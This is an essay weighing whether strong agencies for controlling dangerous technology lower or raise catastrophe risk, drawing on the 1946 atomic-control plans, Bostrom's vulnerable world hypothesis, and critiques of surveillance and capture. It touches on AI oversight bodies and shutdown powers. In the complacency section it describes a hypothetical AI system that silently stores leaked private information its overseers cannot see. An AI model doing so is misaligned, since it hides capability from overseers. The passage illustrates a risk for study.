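# Do powerful agencies for controlling dangerous technology lower or raise the risk of catastrophe?

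## What a protection agency is, and what would count as evidence

A protection agency is a public body with strong powers over a technology and the task of preventing it from causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means an event that would kill millions of people or do lasting damage to civilisation, as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might. The term is a description, not an official title, and has no special connection with the environmental protection agencies that many countries run.

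Proposals for such agencies date back to the months after the first atomic bombs, and campaigners now make similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters argue that some technologies are too dangerous to leave to rival companies and states, so one strong agency should be able to license, inspect, hold or forbid them. Critics answer that the agency itself creates dangers. Other people may become complacent, taking less care because they believe a safeguard exists. The agency's staff, its leaders or the government above it may use its powers, knowledge or materials harmfully. Outsiders may also find it hard to hold the agency accountable. Both sides can be right, in which case whether an agency lowers or raises the risk of catastrophe depends on which effect is larger, and that may vary with the kind of agency.

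Protection agencies go by various names. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by consultants to the US State Department, proposed an "Atomic Development Authority". The campaign group ControlAI wants Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute, which dates from November 2023, into an independent regulator called the "US AI Security Institute". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, gives the closest existing definition. It defines an "existential safety system" as a somewhat autonomous unit of people, machines or both that exists mainly to protect public safety on a scale relevant to human survival, and adds that some present-day government agencies might already qualify.

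That definition is wider than "protection agency" in one respect, because it includes bodies that can only warn, which may be very useful but are not protection agencies. Its examples include a unit that monitors the worldwide spread of manufacturing capacity, one that forecasts hazardous technologies, one that predicts conflicts between powerful organisations and one that helps to issue shutdown commands to automated systems. Of these four, only the last can stop anything; the others warn human authorities and leave any action to them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI companies, where outside evaluators can examine the work and give warnings but have no authority to halt it.

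### Four levels of power

Strong powers come in several kinds, and it helps to sort them by how far the agency reaches.

- The agency may set rules and grant licences. TIME reported on a proposal to outlaw the training of AI systems above a certain threshold in the United States, with a federal AI agency that could later raise the threshold as evidence of safety came in.
- It may inspect others who hold the technology, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.
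- It may have custody, meaning that it possesses or operates the dangerous technology itself, often as a monopoly. The US Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, had exclusive authority over American nuclear development, according to a reference article by EBSCO.
- It may watch people closely enough to stop an act of mass destruction before it happens, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls preventive policing. His illustration is an imaginary "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones.

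One agency can hold several of these powers. The Atomic Development Authority would have run every "intrinsically dangerous" operation itself, from handling raw materials to research on atomic explosives. It would have licensed and lightly inspected safer activities, such as ordinary research and certain power reactors. It would also have kept reviewing the line between dangerous and safe, which the consultants admitted was not sharp. This is also a power, because whoever moves the line decides how large the agency's monopoly is. The consultants left open which changes to the line would need the consent of individual nations, which would go to a United Nations organ such as the Security Council, and which the Authority could make alone.

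The report also gave the Authority what writers on regulation call a dual mandate, a duty both to promote or run a technology and to police its safety. It treats this "dual purpose" as a strength.

The dangers that an agency itself creates differ by level. A corrupt licensing official can approve a reckless project but has no virus or plutonium to steal. An agency with custody keeps the plutonium in its own buildings, within reach of its staff. A surveillance body need not hold any dangerous technology, but its officers could abuse what they know about everybody else. Evidence about one level therefore does not automatically apply to another. A good record at a licensing office, for example, would be weak evidence of how the same government would run a weapons laboratory.

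### Two meanings of "tightly controlled"

When people call for a technology to be "tightly controlled", they usually mean that an agency should have strong control over the technology, but the phrase can also mean that somebody else should have strong control over the agency. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A secret weapons programme may let no outsider near its material while answering to almost nobody, and a small advisory board may be closely overseen but have no power over the technology.

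The 1946 consultants wanted both. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* includes an "overseeing or 'accountability' body" for the Authority, perhaps the Security Council itself, which would work roughly as congressional appropriations and investigating committees do in the United States. But the consultants did not rely on oversight alone. They also proposed to limit what anyone could gain by seizing the Authority's property:

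- The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a government which grabbed the ones on its own soil would face others with similar facilities on theirs.
- It would keep stockpiles small, and as far as practicable in a form unsuitable for bombs.
- It would centralise no more activities than security required.

The consultants estimated that a nation that seized the facilities would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to matter in a war. They regarded a United Nations military guard as little more than a token.

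Those limits are attractive because they would work even if the overseers paid no attention. They suit physical material better than information, since surveillance files can't be denatured. Bostrom's imaginary Panopticon relies instead on more surveillance to control the agency, with software and human overseers monitoring the officers who monitor the public. Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on whether governments should build such a system. He warns that a global government would create a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole, because a harmful ideology or interest group might capture it permanently.

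### Accountability, independence and transparency

Accountability is a more precise term than oversight. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, less formally, the press.

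Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The forum does not have to punish anyone or impose the consequence itself. For example, many national auditors cannot force an agency to change, but they can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency's head.

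Suppose an inspector visits a laboratory that stores a lethal virus and finds thirty-nine vials in the freezer but forty in the log. The laboratory's director has to explain the gap. The inspector can ask for the access records, find the explanation inadequate and suspend the licence. The laboratory is the actor, the inspector is the forum, and every element of the definition is present. Now suppose the inspector signed the log without opening the freezer. The laboratory's accountability to the agency does not address the inspector's failure, so the agency needs a forum of its own. This could be a parliamentary committee that can summon the chief inspector, ask how many freezers the staff really open, and cut the budget or end the chief's career if the answer is bad.

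Transparency differs from accountability. An agency that puts every inspection report on its website is transparent, but no particular reader has a duty to study the reports, and the agency owes no reader an answer. Publication helps a forum do its work but cannot replace it. An agency can also keep secrets from the public and still give an account in private. In its initial report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) accepted that it had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", even about its methods of protecting secrets. In Bovens's scheme, informing the forum is only the first stage, and questioning and judgement have to follow.

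An agency's independence depends on who can give it orders or pay it. Rosenbacke and colleagues' test for the outside evaluators of AI companies is that the company should neither pay them nor be able to hold them to account, even if they work inside its building. This kind of independence guards against regulatory capture, in which the regulated interests steer the regulator. An independent agency may or may not be accountable. For example, a minister who has no right to tell an inspector which laboratory to close may still have the right to demand reasons afterwards. Dictating each closure would give the minister control over the inspector, but giving an order is different from hearing an account, so Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several.

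Paperwork can blur these distinctions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on every consequential decision, but they concede that the record alone yields only "answerability". They call the name "decoration" unless the person's explanation can lead to a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction.

### Why there is no direct test

Nobody can directly test whether protection agencies work by checking whether catastrophes become rarer as agencies become stronger, mainly because catastrophes are so rare.

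Many years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that an agency reduces risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year when no agency exists. A good agency halves that chance to 0.5 per cent, and a bad one doubles it to 2 per cent. The chance of getting through fifty years without a catastrophe is then 78 per cent with the good agency (0.995⁵⁰) and 36 per cent with the bad one (0.98⁵⁰). An observer who began by thinking the two kinds of agency equally likely, and then saw fifty quiet years, should put the odds that the agency is good at only about two to one, even though the yearly risk is four times higher under the bad agency. If the yearly risks were smaller, the observer would learn even less.

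Much longer records do support firmer conclusions. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) note that humans have existed for some 200,000 years, and calculate that they would probably not have lasted this long if the chance of natural extinction were above 1 in 500 per century. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eight decades. For the risk of nuclear war, Beckstead and Ord fall back on President Kennedy's later estimate that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". His estimate is worth taking seriously, but it is one man's impression rather than a frequency.

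An agency's successes are also hard to see, because a day on which it prevents an attack may look like any other day. Beckstead and Ord point out that regulators and industries notice the burdens of regulation, while its benefits are "widely dispersed and largely invisible". They call this a classic recipe for regulatory failure. Failures can be just as hard to see, since an agency whose safeguards have decayed can look exactly like one that works. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that many dangers stay latent for years, so an accident may come only after the responsible manager has moved on. A calm decade or a disaster may therefore reflect the care or neglect of earlier managers. Drills can expose some hidden failures. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", though they also warn against treating the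 number of stops as a score.

Researchers also cannot compare this world with one that never had the agencies. Governments set up agencies for the technologies that frightened them most, at times when weapons and alliances were changing anyway. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 could be due to deterrence, treaties, agencies or luck, and there is no way to separate their effects. For smaller hazards, societies get around such difficulties by trial and error. Airlines, for example, became safer partly by studying crashes. Beckstead and Ord note that nobody can rely on this method where a single error could be final.

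What remains is evidence about parts of the argument:

- Simple mathematical models can show what would have to be true for an agency to lower total risk, but not whether it is true of any real agency.
- Experiments can show that a safeguard, an audit or a position of power changes how people behave, although the stakes are small and the participants are rarely guarding anything that could destroy a city.
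- Case histories can show in detail how an agency went wrong or stayed sound; they cannot show how often.
- Records of accidents, thefts and leaks supply events frequent enough to count. A stricter agency may find and report more of them, though, and the step from a missing vial to a catastrophe is still guesswork.
- Comparisons between weapons treaties with and without inspectors come nearest to a control group, but there are only a handful of treaties, and the weapons differ as much as the inspections do.
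- Research on accountability can show how courts, auditors and parliaments affect ordinary public bodies, most of which do not work in secret or store anything lethal.
- The first AI oversight bodies bear directly on today's proposals, and have existed for too short a time to have much of a record.

Case histories need particular care because researchers often pick them by how they ended. *ARCHES* recommends studying failures and successes together. For failures, it cites Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which predicts catastrophic failure in hazardous systems whose parts interact in complex and tightly coupled ways. For successes, it cites studies of "high reliability organizations", including two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system. Someone who reads only about disasters will find bad management everywhere but won't learn how often the same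 management does no harm, while reading only about successes makes it hard to tell good habits from good luck. An aircraft carrier's crew also learns by practising its dangerous work constantly and seeing its mistakes quickly, and an agency guarding against a once-in-a-century catastrophe does not get that experience.

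## The argument for preventing catastrophe through a central agency

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. The usual proposal at the time was to outlaw the bomb, let nations keep their reactors and uranium plants for peaceful use, and send inspectors to check for cheating. The consultants started from the same idea, but after more than seven weeks of work they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not work. They published their findings in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

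### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

Inspection is difficult because a nation does mostly the same things to produce atomic power as to produce atomic bombs, and a reactor that supplies heat also makes plutonium. An inspector who finds a working reactor has therefore found nothing illegal, and must work out what the owner means to do with the plutonium. This takes many inspectors, and the consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium. The inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as gauges, and somebody would also have to keep track of where the country's scientists worked.

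The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job, and feared it would attract the sort of man who had joined Prohibition enforcement squads. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, because they could not search for a kind of factory they didn't know was possible. Above all, the consultants thought national rivalry would wreck the system. Every inspection implies that a government may be cheating, and a government that suspects another of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

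International ownership avoids much of this difficulty. If only an international authority may mine uranium, then any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. Inspectors need only find out whether the mine exists, which is far easier than finding out what it is for. The authority's staff would run reactors themselves, so they would know the newest methods, and the work would attract better people. Some inspection would still be needed. Engineers would visit the power reactors that the authority licensed, partly to give advice, and the authority might ask a body such as the International Court to seek access to a suspicious site.

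This is a good argument for custody, but it depends heavily on the properties of uranium. The consultants believed that nobody could make an atomic explosive without uranium, and that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, which would limit the number of places to watch. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that by the 1950s uranium ore had proved so much more abundant than the consultants had believed that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

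The argument also compares the authority only with competing nations. The consultants judged that dangerous work would be "far less dangerous" in the hands of a body that acted for everyone, because it would have no rival to race. Having no rival removes a motive for building bombs, but it doesn't make the people doing the work careful.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to American presidents, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the international authority but changed the response to countries that broke the rules. The consultants had wanted early danger signals, after which other nations could decide how to respond. Baruch wanted punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes this punishment as automatic.

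He also said when the United States would give up its own bombs, a question the consultants had left open. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans would cut their arsenal in stages, each after a stage of international control was complete.

There is a reason for each change. If a great power can veto its own punishment, the rules bind only weaker countries, and a country that disarms before any controls exist can only hope that others will not arm. The Soviet Union objected because it believed that the Americans had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, did not want Western inspectors on its territory, and would have had to accept controls while the United States still had bombs. It proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards. The Americans refused because, without verification, they could not have ruled out a secret Soviet programme. Either order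 would have left one side exposed during the transition, however well the agency was designed.

Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that Baruch's speech was warmly received, but that some delegates privately complained that the veto clause was "unrealistic". In *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, Peter Kihss (1946), who reported from the meeting, writes that the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then opposed the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed.

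Milder terms might have kept the talks going for longer, but they seem unlikely to have stopped the Soviet bomb programme. Summerscales writes that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the consultants' version, and quotes Oppenheimer's complaint that Baruch's was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The timing supports Gromyko's view, because Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

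Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reviewed the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology is frightening enough, though this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The episode is evidence about whether rival powers will create a strong agency, but not about whether the agency would have made anyone safer, because nobody built it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957, does not own the world's uranium.

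### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The 1946 consultants could rely on bombs being hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had been easy to make. In his thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard can't keep this secret for long, because he has to explain the danger to other physicists to persuade them not to publish, and some would discover the method on their own. Governments can't collect all the glass and metal either. Soon any science student can destroy a city, and Bostrom thinks some people would choose to do so.

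Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back once it has been drawn.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade.

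The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone wants forbidden. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many want money or power, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. These few might act out of hatred, delusion or revenge, or just to see what would happen, and the threat of punishment does not stop them. He finds it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

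A black ball could do its damage in four ways, which Bostrom numbers a little oddly:

- Destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups (Type-1). How easy it has to be depends on how much one attack destroys. If five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.
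- A few powerful actors gain strong incentives to do something enormously destructive (Type-2a). The Cold War would have been more dangerous if each side could have found and destroyed the other's missile submarines, because whoever struck first might then have escaped retaliation.
- A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up (Type-2b). Bostrom's example is an imaginary climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
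- A technology carries a hidden hazard, and even people who cooperate well decide to go ahead because they misjudge it (Type-0). Physicists can make large mistakes of this sort. In 1954 they expected the American bomb test Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would play no part.

### Why gentler remedies fall short

Stopping all research would prevent any new dangerous technology from being invented. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and so harmful that, if permanent, the stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This can delay the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem if an effective defence is much harder to invent than the weapon.

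Changing people's motives works best where only a few actors matter. If two nuclear powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, they would have much less to fear from a first strike. Changing motives works badly against the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. Halving their number saves civilisation only if a new technology requires more attackers than the remaining half can supply, but no more than the full group could. Nobody knows beforehand whether one attacker will be able to kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number needed could be one, a hundred or several thousand. Halving the group makes a difference in only a narrow part of that range. Bostrom suggests that it might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, rather than 50.

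Restricting materials works well for rare ones such as plutonium but barely works for common ones such as glass. Secrecy fails when somebody else rediscovers the idea. If one laboratory is more careful, that achieves little if a less cautious one soon gets the same technology.

Bostrom wants a general solution that would protect against almost any black ball, and each of these remedies plainly fails by that standard. This doesn't settle how well they would work against a particular technology whose properties people already understand, so the story of the glass bomb gives regulators no reason to stop guarding plutonium.

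### Watching everyone, and governing states

Bostrom thinks preventive policing would work against technology that makes destruction easy. In his "High-tech Panopticon", a wearable tag sends video and sound to software that classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer, who can ask the wearer to explain, request a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Citizens may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

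Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, continuous monitoring of the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He uses this figure as a condition, not as an estimate of what the system would cost. For the 7.7 billion or so people alive in 2019, when he published the paper, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks savings on ordinary crime, courts and prisons might more than cover this, provided the system worked as intended.

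Whether a central agency could stop an attack depends on the weapon. Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from innocent activity. The agency would have a fair chance of stopping a plot that needs a month in a laboratory, but may not if the preparations take ten minutes at a kitchen table and look like cooking.

Policing citizens does little to restrain governments. Bostrom suspects that better domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. He wants global governance strong enough to prohibit the use of weapons that states are tempted to use, everywhere and with whatever inspection that takes. The world body might keep some nuclear weapons in case anyone cheated. Such an institution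 would need the kind of consent that the Soviet Union withheld in 1946. Bostrom notes that one superpower would also satisfy his argument if it were dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency.

### The least careful state

If a single release of an engineered virus could kill billions, and every state except one watches its laboratories closely, everyone's safety depends on the remaining state. Even a well-meaning, well-run state might fail to watch closely enough, in Bostrom's example because it values personal freedom too highly or gives its citizens a constitutional right to privacy.

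Economists call protection of this kind a weakest-link public good. Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced the idea in 1983, imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The water comes in over the lowest stretch, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. Scott Barrett has applied the idea to the eradication of diseases, where an infection that remains in one country can spread back to all the others.

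The best reason for making an agency international is that national rules apply only within one country. The United States, for instance, vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom points out that nobody coordinates such rules worldwide. However strict the American rules are, a determined person can look for a country with laxer ones.

Not every danger depends on the weakest country, though. Climate change depends on total greenhouse gas emissions, so the world can tolerate a few countries that cheat. A country without advanced laboratories is not a weak link for a weapon that requires them. Even where the weakest country does determine everyone's safety, a central agency may be unnecessary, because rich states can sometimes pay poorer ones to improve their safeguards. Paying helps a government that lacks money or skill, but it is much less likely to work with one that objects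 to the rules or wants the weapon.

### Building the machinery before the danger appears

Bostrom argues that if governments wait until somebody draws a black ball to build the surveillance system or the world authority, they may not have time. Waiting would spare everyone the drawbacks until then, but the warning could be as short as hours or days, while something like the Panopticon would take many years to build. For example, a biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder.

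International agreement is also slow. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that the record isn't uniformly bad, since the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone-destroying chemicals. But that problem developed slowly and left time to negotiate.

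He suggests building the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He admits that even an idle system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", could make oppression more likely. But he argues that building it might still be less dangerous if a careful project begun in calm times prevents a worse one begun in a panic.

The timing argument has two awkward consequences. First, before the danger appears, nobody knows which materials or skills it will involve, so nobody can list what to license. To be ready for any danger, an agency must be able to watch nearly everything, so the argument favours surveillance over licensing. Second, Bostrom expects that people would support extreme measures after the loss of a few great cities, but that without such proof they may never find the will to act. He is therefore asking governments to build the most intrusive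 systems when the public has least reason to accept them.

### How much power the argument supports

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. If it is true, a general ability to protect civilisation requires much stronger preventive policing and global governance. This gives a reason to favour both, and the reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not say whether this reason outweighs the objections. He says little about the practical difficulties and almost nothing about the downsides, and warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. One objection, that the agency may itself be a source of catastrophe, bears directly on whether his reason is enough.

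The powers he argues for are also narrow. The policing would cover only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the global governance would cover only disputes in which failure would devastate civilisation. Neither requires an agency that can settle ordinary political questions, although a system able to do these jobs might well be able to do others.

How much power an agency needs depends on the danger, and only some dangers call for custody or surveillance:

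| Where the danger comes from | Least power likely to deal with it |
|---|---|
| Specialised equipment or a small group of experts | Licensing and inspection, including background checks on staff |
| A scarce material whose peaceful and military uses overlap | Custody, on the 1946 argument |
| Common materials that anyone can use | Surveillance of the whole population |
| States tempted to strike first | International inspection with power to compel, and perhaps custody of some weapons |
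| Many people each doing slight, visible damage | Rules, with penalties after the fact |
| A hidden hazard in a new technology | Review before a licence, if the reviewers know more than the inventors |

Only the third of these dangers requires surveillance of everybody, and nobody is known to have discovered a technology of that kind. For the present, Bostrom suggests much milder measures than his Panopticon, including tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking who buys them, and screening and monitoring laboratory staff. He would also have a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. An agency could do all of this through licensing and inspection. He warns that such measures cover only some possible black balls and may not work for long, since a technique that needs a specialist laboratory today may not need one in ten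 years.

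## The argument that the agency adds risk of its own

Bostrom wrote almost nothing about the downsides of preventive policing and global governance, because he thought people already knew them well. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that anyone who searches for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should search just as hard for unfamiliar drawbacks. Hanson also doubted that the outside danger was growing. He had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. The lack of a strong past trend can't rule out a sudden break like Bostrom's glass bomb, but it matters for the comparison because if the outside danger is small, even a modest danger from the agency may exceed it.

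Critics worry that people may take less care because the agency exists, and that people may use what the agency controls to do harm.

### Complacency in laboratories, agencies and parliaments

Suppose a laboratory tests its air filters every week because nobody else will, and the government then sets up an agency whose inspectors test them twice a year. The laboratory's director, who has a tight budget, expects the inspectors to catch whatever her staff miss and cuts her own tests to one a month. The inspectors don't look very hard, since they assume that a licensed laboratory tests its own filters. Because each side relies on the other, a torn filter may go unnoticed for longer than before the agency existed. In *ARCHES*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger warn of a similar problem with committees, where adding more groups to the oversight of a dangerous system can diffuse responsibility, even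 for problems that everyone knows about.

Official standards can add risk by entrenching security methods that don't work. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe how small software companies follow whatever counts as best practice, because real security costs more and attackers prefer bigger targets. They expect companies and governments to respond to a major breach by putting even more effort into the standard methods, including ones that cannot work, and avoiding better ones as experimental. An agency that wrote best practice into its licences could strengthen this habit, since a licensed company has less reason to ask whether the methods work.

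The best reply is that inspection also gives laboratories a reason to be careful. A director who could lose her licence over a torn filter may test her filters more often. Much depends on whether the inspector mainly punishes carelessness or mainly fixes the problems it causes. Even if the laboratory does relax, the agency raises the risk only if the laboratory reduces its own protection by more than the agency adds.

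Complacency among the agency's own staff develops more slowly. Catastrophes are so rare that an inspector can work for forty years without seeing one. Each check takes time, and skipping one almost never has a visible result. Staff skip a check once, then regularly, and new recruits learn that skipping it is normal procedure.

A good backup can hide the decay of other safeguards. Critch and Krueger give the example of an AI system that ignores any private information that leaks to it. Because the system doesn't act on the leaks, its overseers may conclude that there are none. If somebody later disables the feature that ignores leaks, the system can use a large store of leaked information. In a laboratory, a good filter on the building's air outlet could likewise conceal a faulty safety cabinet for years.

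An agency can counter this by running drills and planting faults for its staff to find. Some agencies also get frequent practice from their ordinary work. An inspectorate that visits a thousand laboratories will find minor faults every week, so its staff can see that looking is worthwhile. A surveillance force watching for a single plot that could kill millions gets little feedback of this kind, and most of its alarms will be false.

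Legislators can become complacent once they have created the agency. After a frightening accident, they pass a law and move on. Research into vaccines or cuts in dangerous stockpiles may then seem less urgent, and after ten quiet years the agency's budget looks like an easy saving. The agency's head may not correct the impression that all is well, because admitting that large dangers remain can look like admitting failure.

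On the other hand, an agency provides a permanent staff to work on the danger and a budget that officials have to defend every year. Without one, legislators might have forgotten the danger altogether. Whether the agency causes neglect depends on what they would have done instead. If they would only have held a couple of hearings, the agency has displaced very little.

### Temptation inside the agency

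To stop people from making a weapon, an agency must be able to recognize attempts to make one, so it collects samples, designs and lists of weak points and keeps them secret. Secrecy limits who could steal the material but also makes a theft less likely to be noticed. Someone with access may eventually steal it because they are angry, in debt, under threat or curious.

An agency that searches for easy methods of mass destruction in order to guard against them would pay scientists to do research that curiosity already tempts some of them to do. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself and thought it irresistible to anyone who approached them as a scientist. Nielsen, also a physicist, feels a similar pull towards proving that some such method exists, but thinks scientists ought to resist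 it.

Once somebody has found a method, even a hint can help others find it. Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, who designed American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee he knew of a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design himself.

An agency with custody of plutonium can fairly reply that somebody would hold it even if the agency did not. If the agency moves the contents of forty poorly guarded storerooms into one good vault, fewer people can reach the material, and the insider threat may fall. But a single traitor could do more damage, because all the material is in one place.

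This reply works for material that already exists but not for new knowledge. If the agency's researchers hadn't looked for a new pathogen, there might have been no recipe to steal. The temptation argument is therefore stronger against research into possible threats than against guarding old stockpiles.

The same problem affects a proposal by the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he wants researchers to map the technologies that could exist, so that humanity can identify Bostrom's black balls in advance and avoid developing them. A good map would be as useful to a government that wanted to acquire these technologies as to one that wanted to avoid them.

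### The agency as a prize

An agency that can search any building or read any message is valuable to people who have no interest in preventing catastrophes. They have a reason to seek posts in it or win control of the government above it. Over many years some of them are likely to succeed, even if the agency's founders were honest, because the founders don't choose all their successors.

Fear makes such powers easier to obtain. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of responding to threats with emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp write that its provisions broadly underpin the American surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They point out that temporary measures often become permanent, and they expect preventing human extinction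 to be an especially good excuse for emergency powers because it could justify almost any measure.

Cremer and Kemp's main example is nuclear weapons. The danger of a sudden attack gave the United States a reason to let the president alone order a nuclear strike, an arrangement that the scholar Elaine Scarry calls "thermonuclear monarchy". The danger also gave the military and intelligence services a reason for unprecedented secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but they say it weakened democratic control.

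They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The finding is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the powers caused any deaths, because an incompetent government might both use more emergency powers and lose more lives.

Cremer and Kemp observe that the main creators of catastrophic hazards are often those who control surveillance, such as military establishments, large technology firms and powerful states. If the same government runs a bioweapons programme and the agency that watches for bioweapons, the agency is unlikely to inspect the government's own laboratories.

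Critch and Krueger also take seriously the danger of having no such agency. They accept that people could misuse an "existential safety system", accidentally or on purpose, and they expect this fear to lead many countries to demand a share in running it. If the countries can't agree on how to share control, nobody builds the system. Humanity then either bears more risk or gives up valuable activities that the system would have made safe. The sociologist James Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, similarly grants that government carries risks but replies that anarchy does too.

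Shared control reduces some kinds of misuse. One government might accept a small chance of global disaster to advance its own political programme, but its partners would face the danger without wanting the programme, so they have good reason to object. Critch and Krueger suggest letting each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown. They also warn that members may collude against the public, fall into groupthink, or become so dependent on one another that one member's failure brings down the rest. A shutdown that any member can start is a safeguard only if stopping is safe, so it would suit a risky experiment much better than a network of alarms.

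### What a surveillance state would do to stay in power

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He sets aside liberty and other values, and tries to show that the state would fail even at preventing catastrophe, the one job that might justify it.

To prevent catastrophes for centuries, a state must stay in power for centuries, so it has to find and defeat rebels as well as terrorists. Tabarrok thinks at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent such a state. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, so executing dissenters could itself be a catastrophe. Tabarrok adds that the government would find it useful to blame unpopular groups for its failures, as many governments already do.

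Some historical evidence supports this argument. Tabarrok notes that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and that the governments of the Soviet Union and Communist China together probably killed more than 100 million people. Many of those deaths occurred inside the states' own borders, so abolishing war between countries would not have prevented them. None of these cases reached 15 per cent of the world's population, which would be about 1.2 billion people today, but he thinks no other human actors have come as close.

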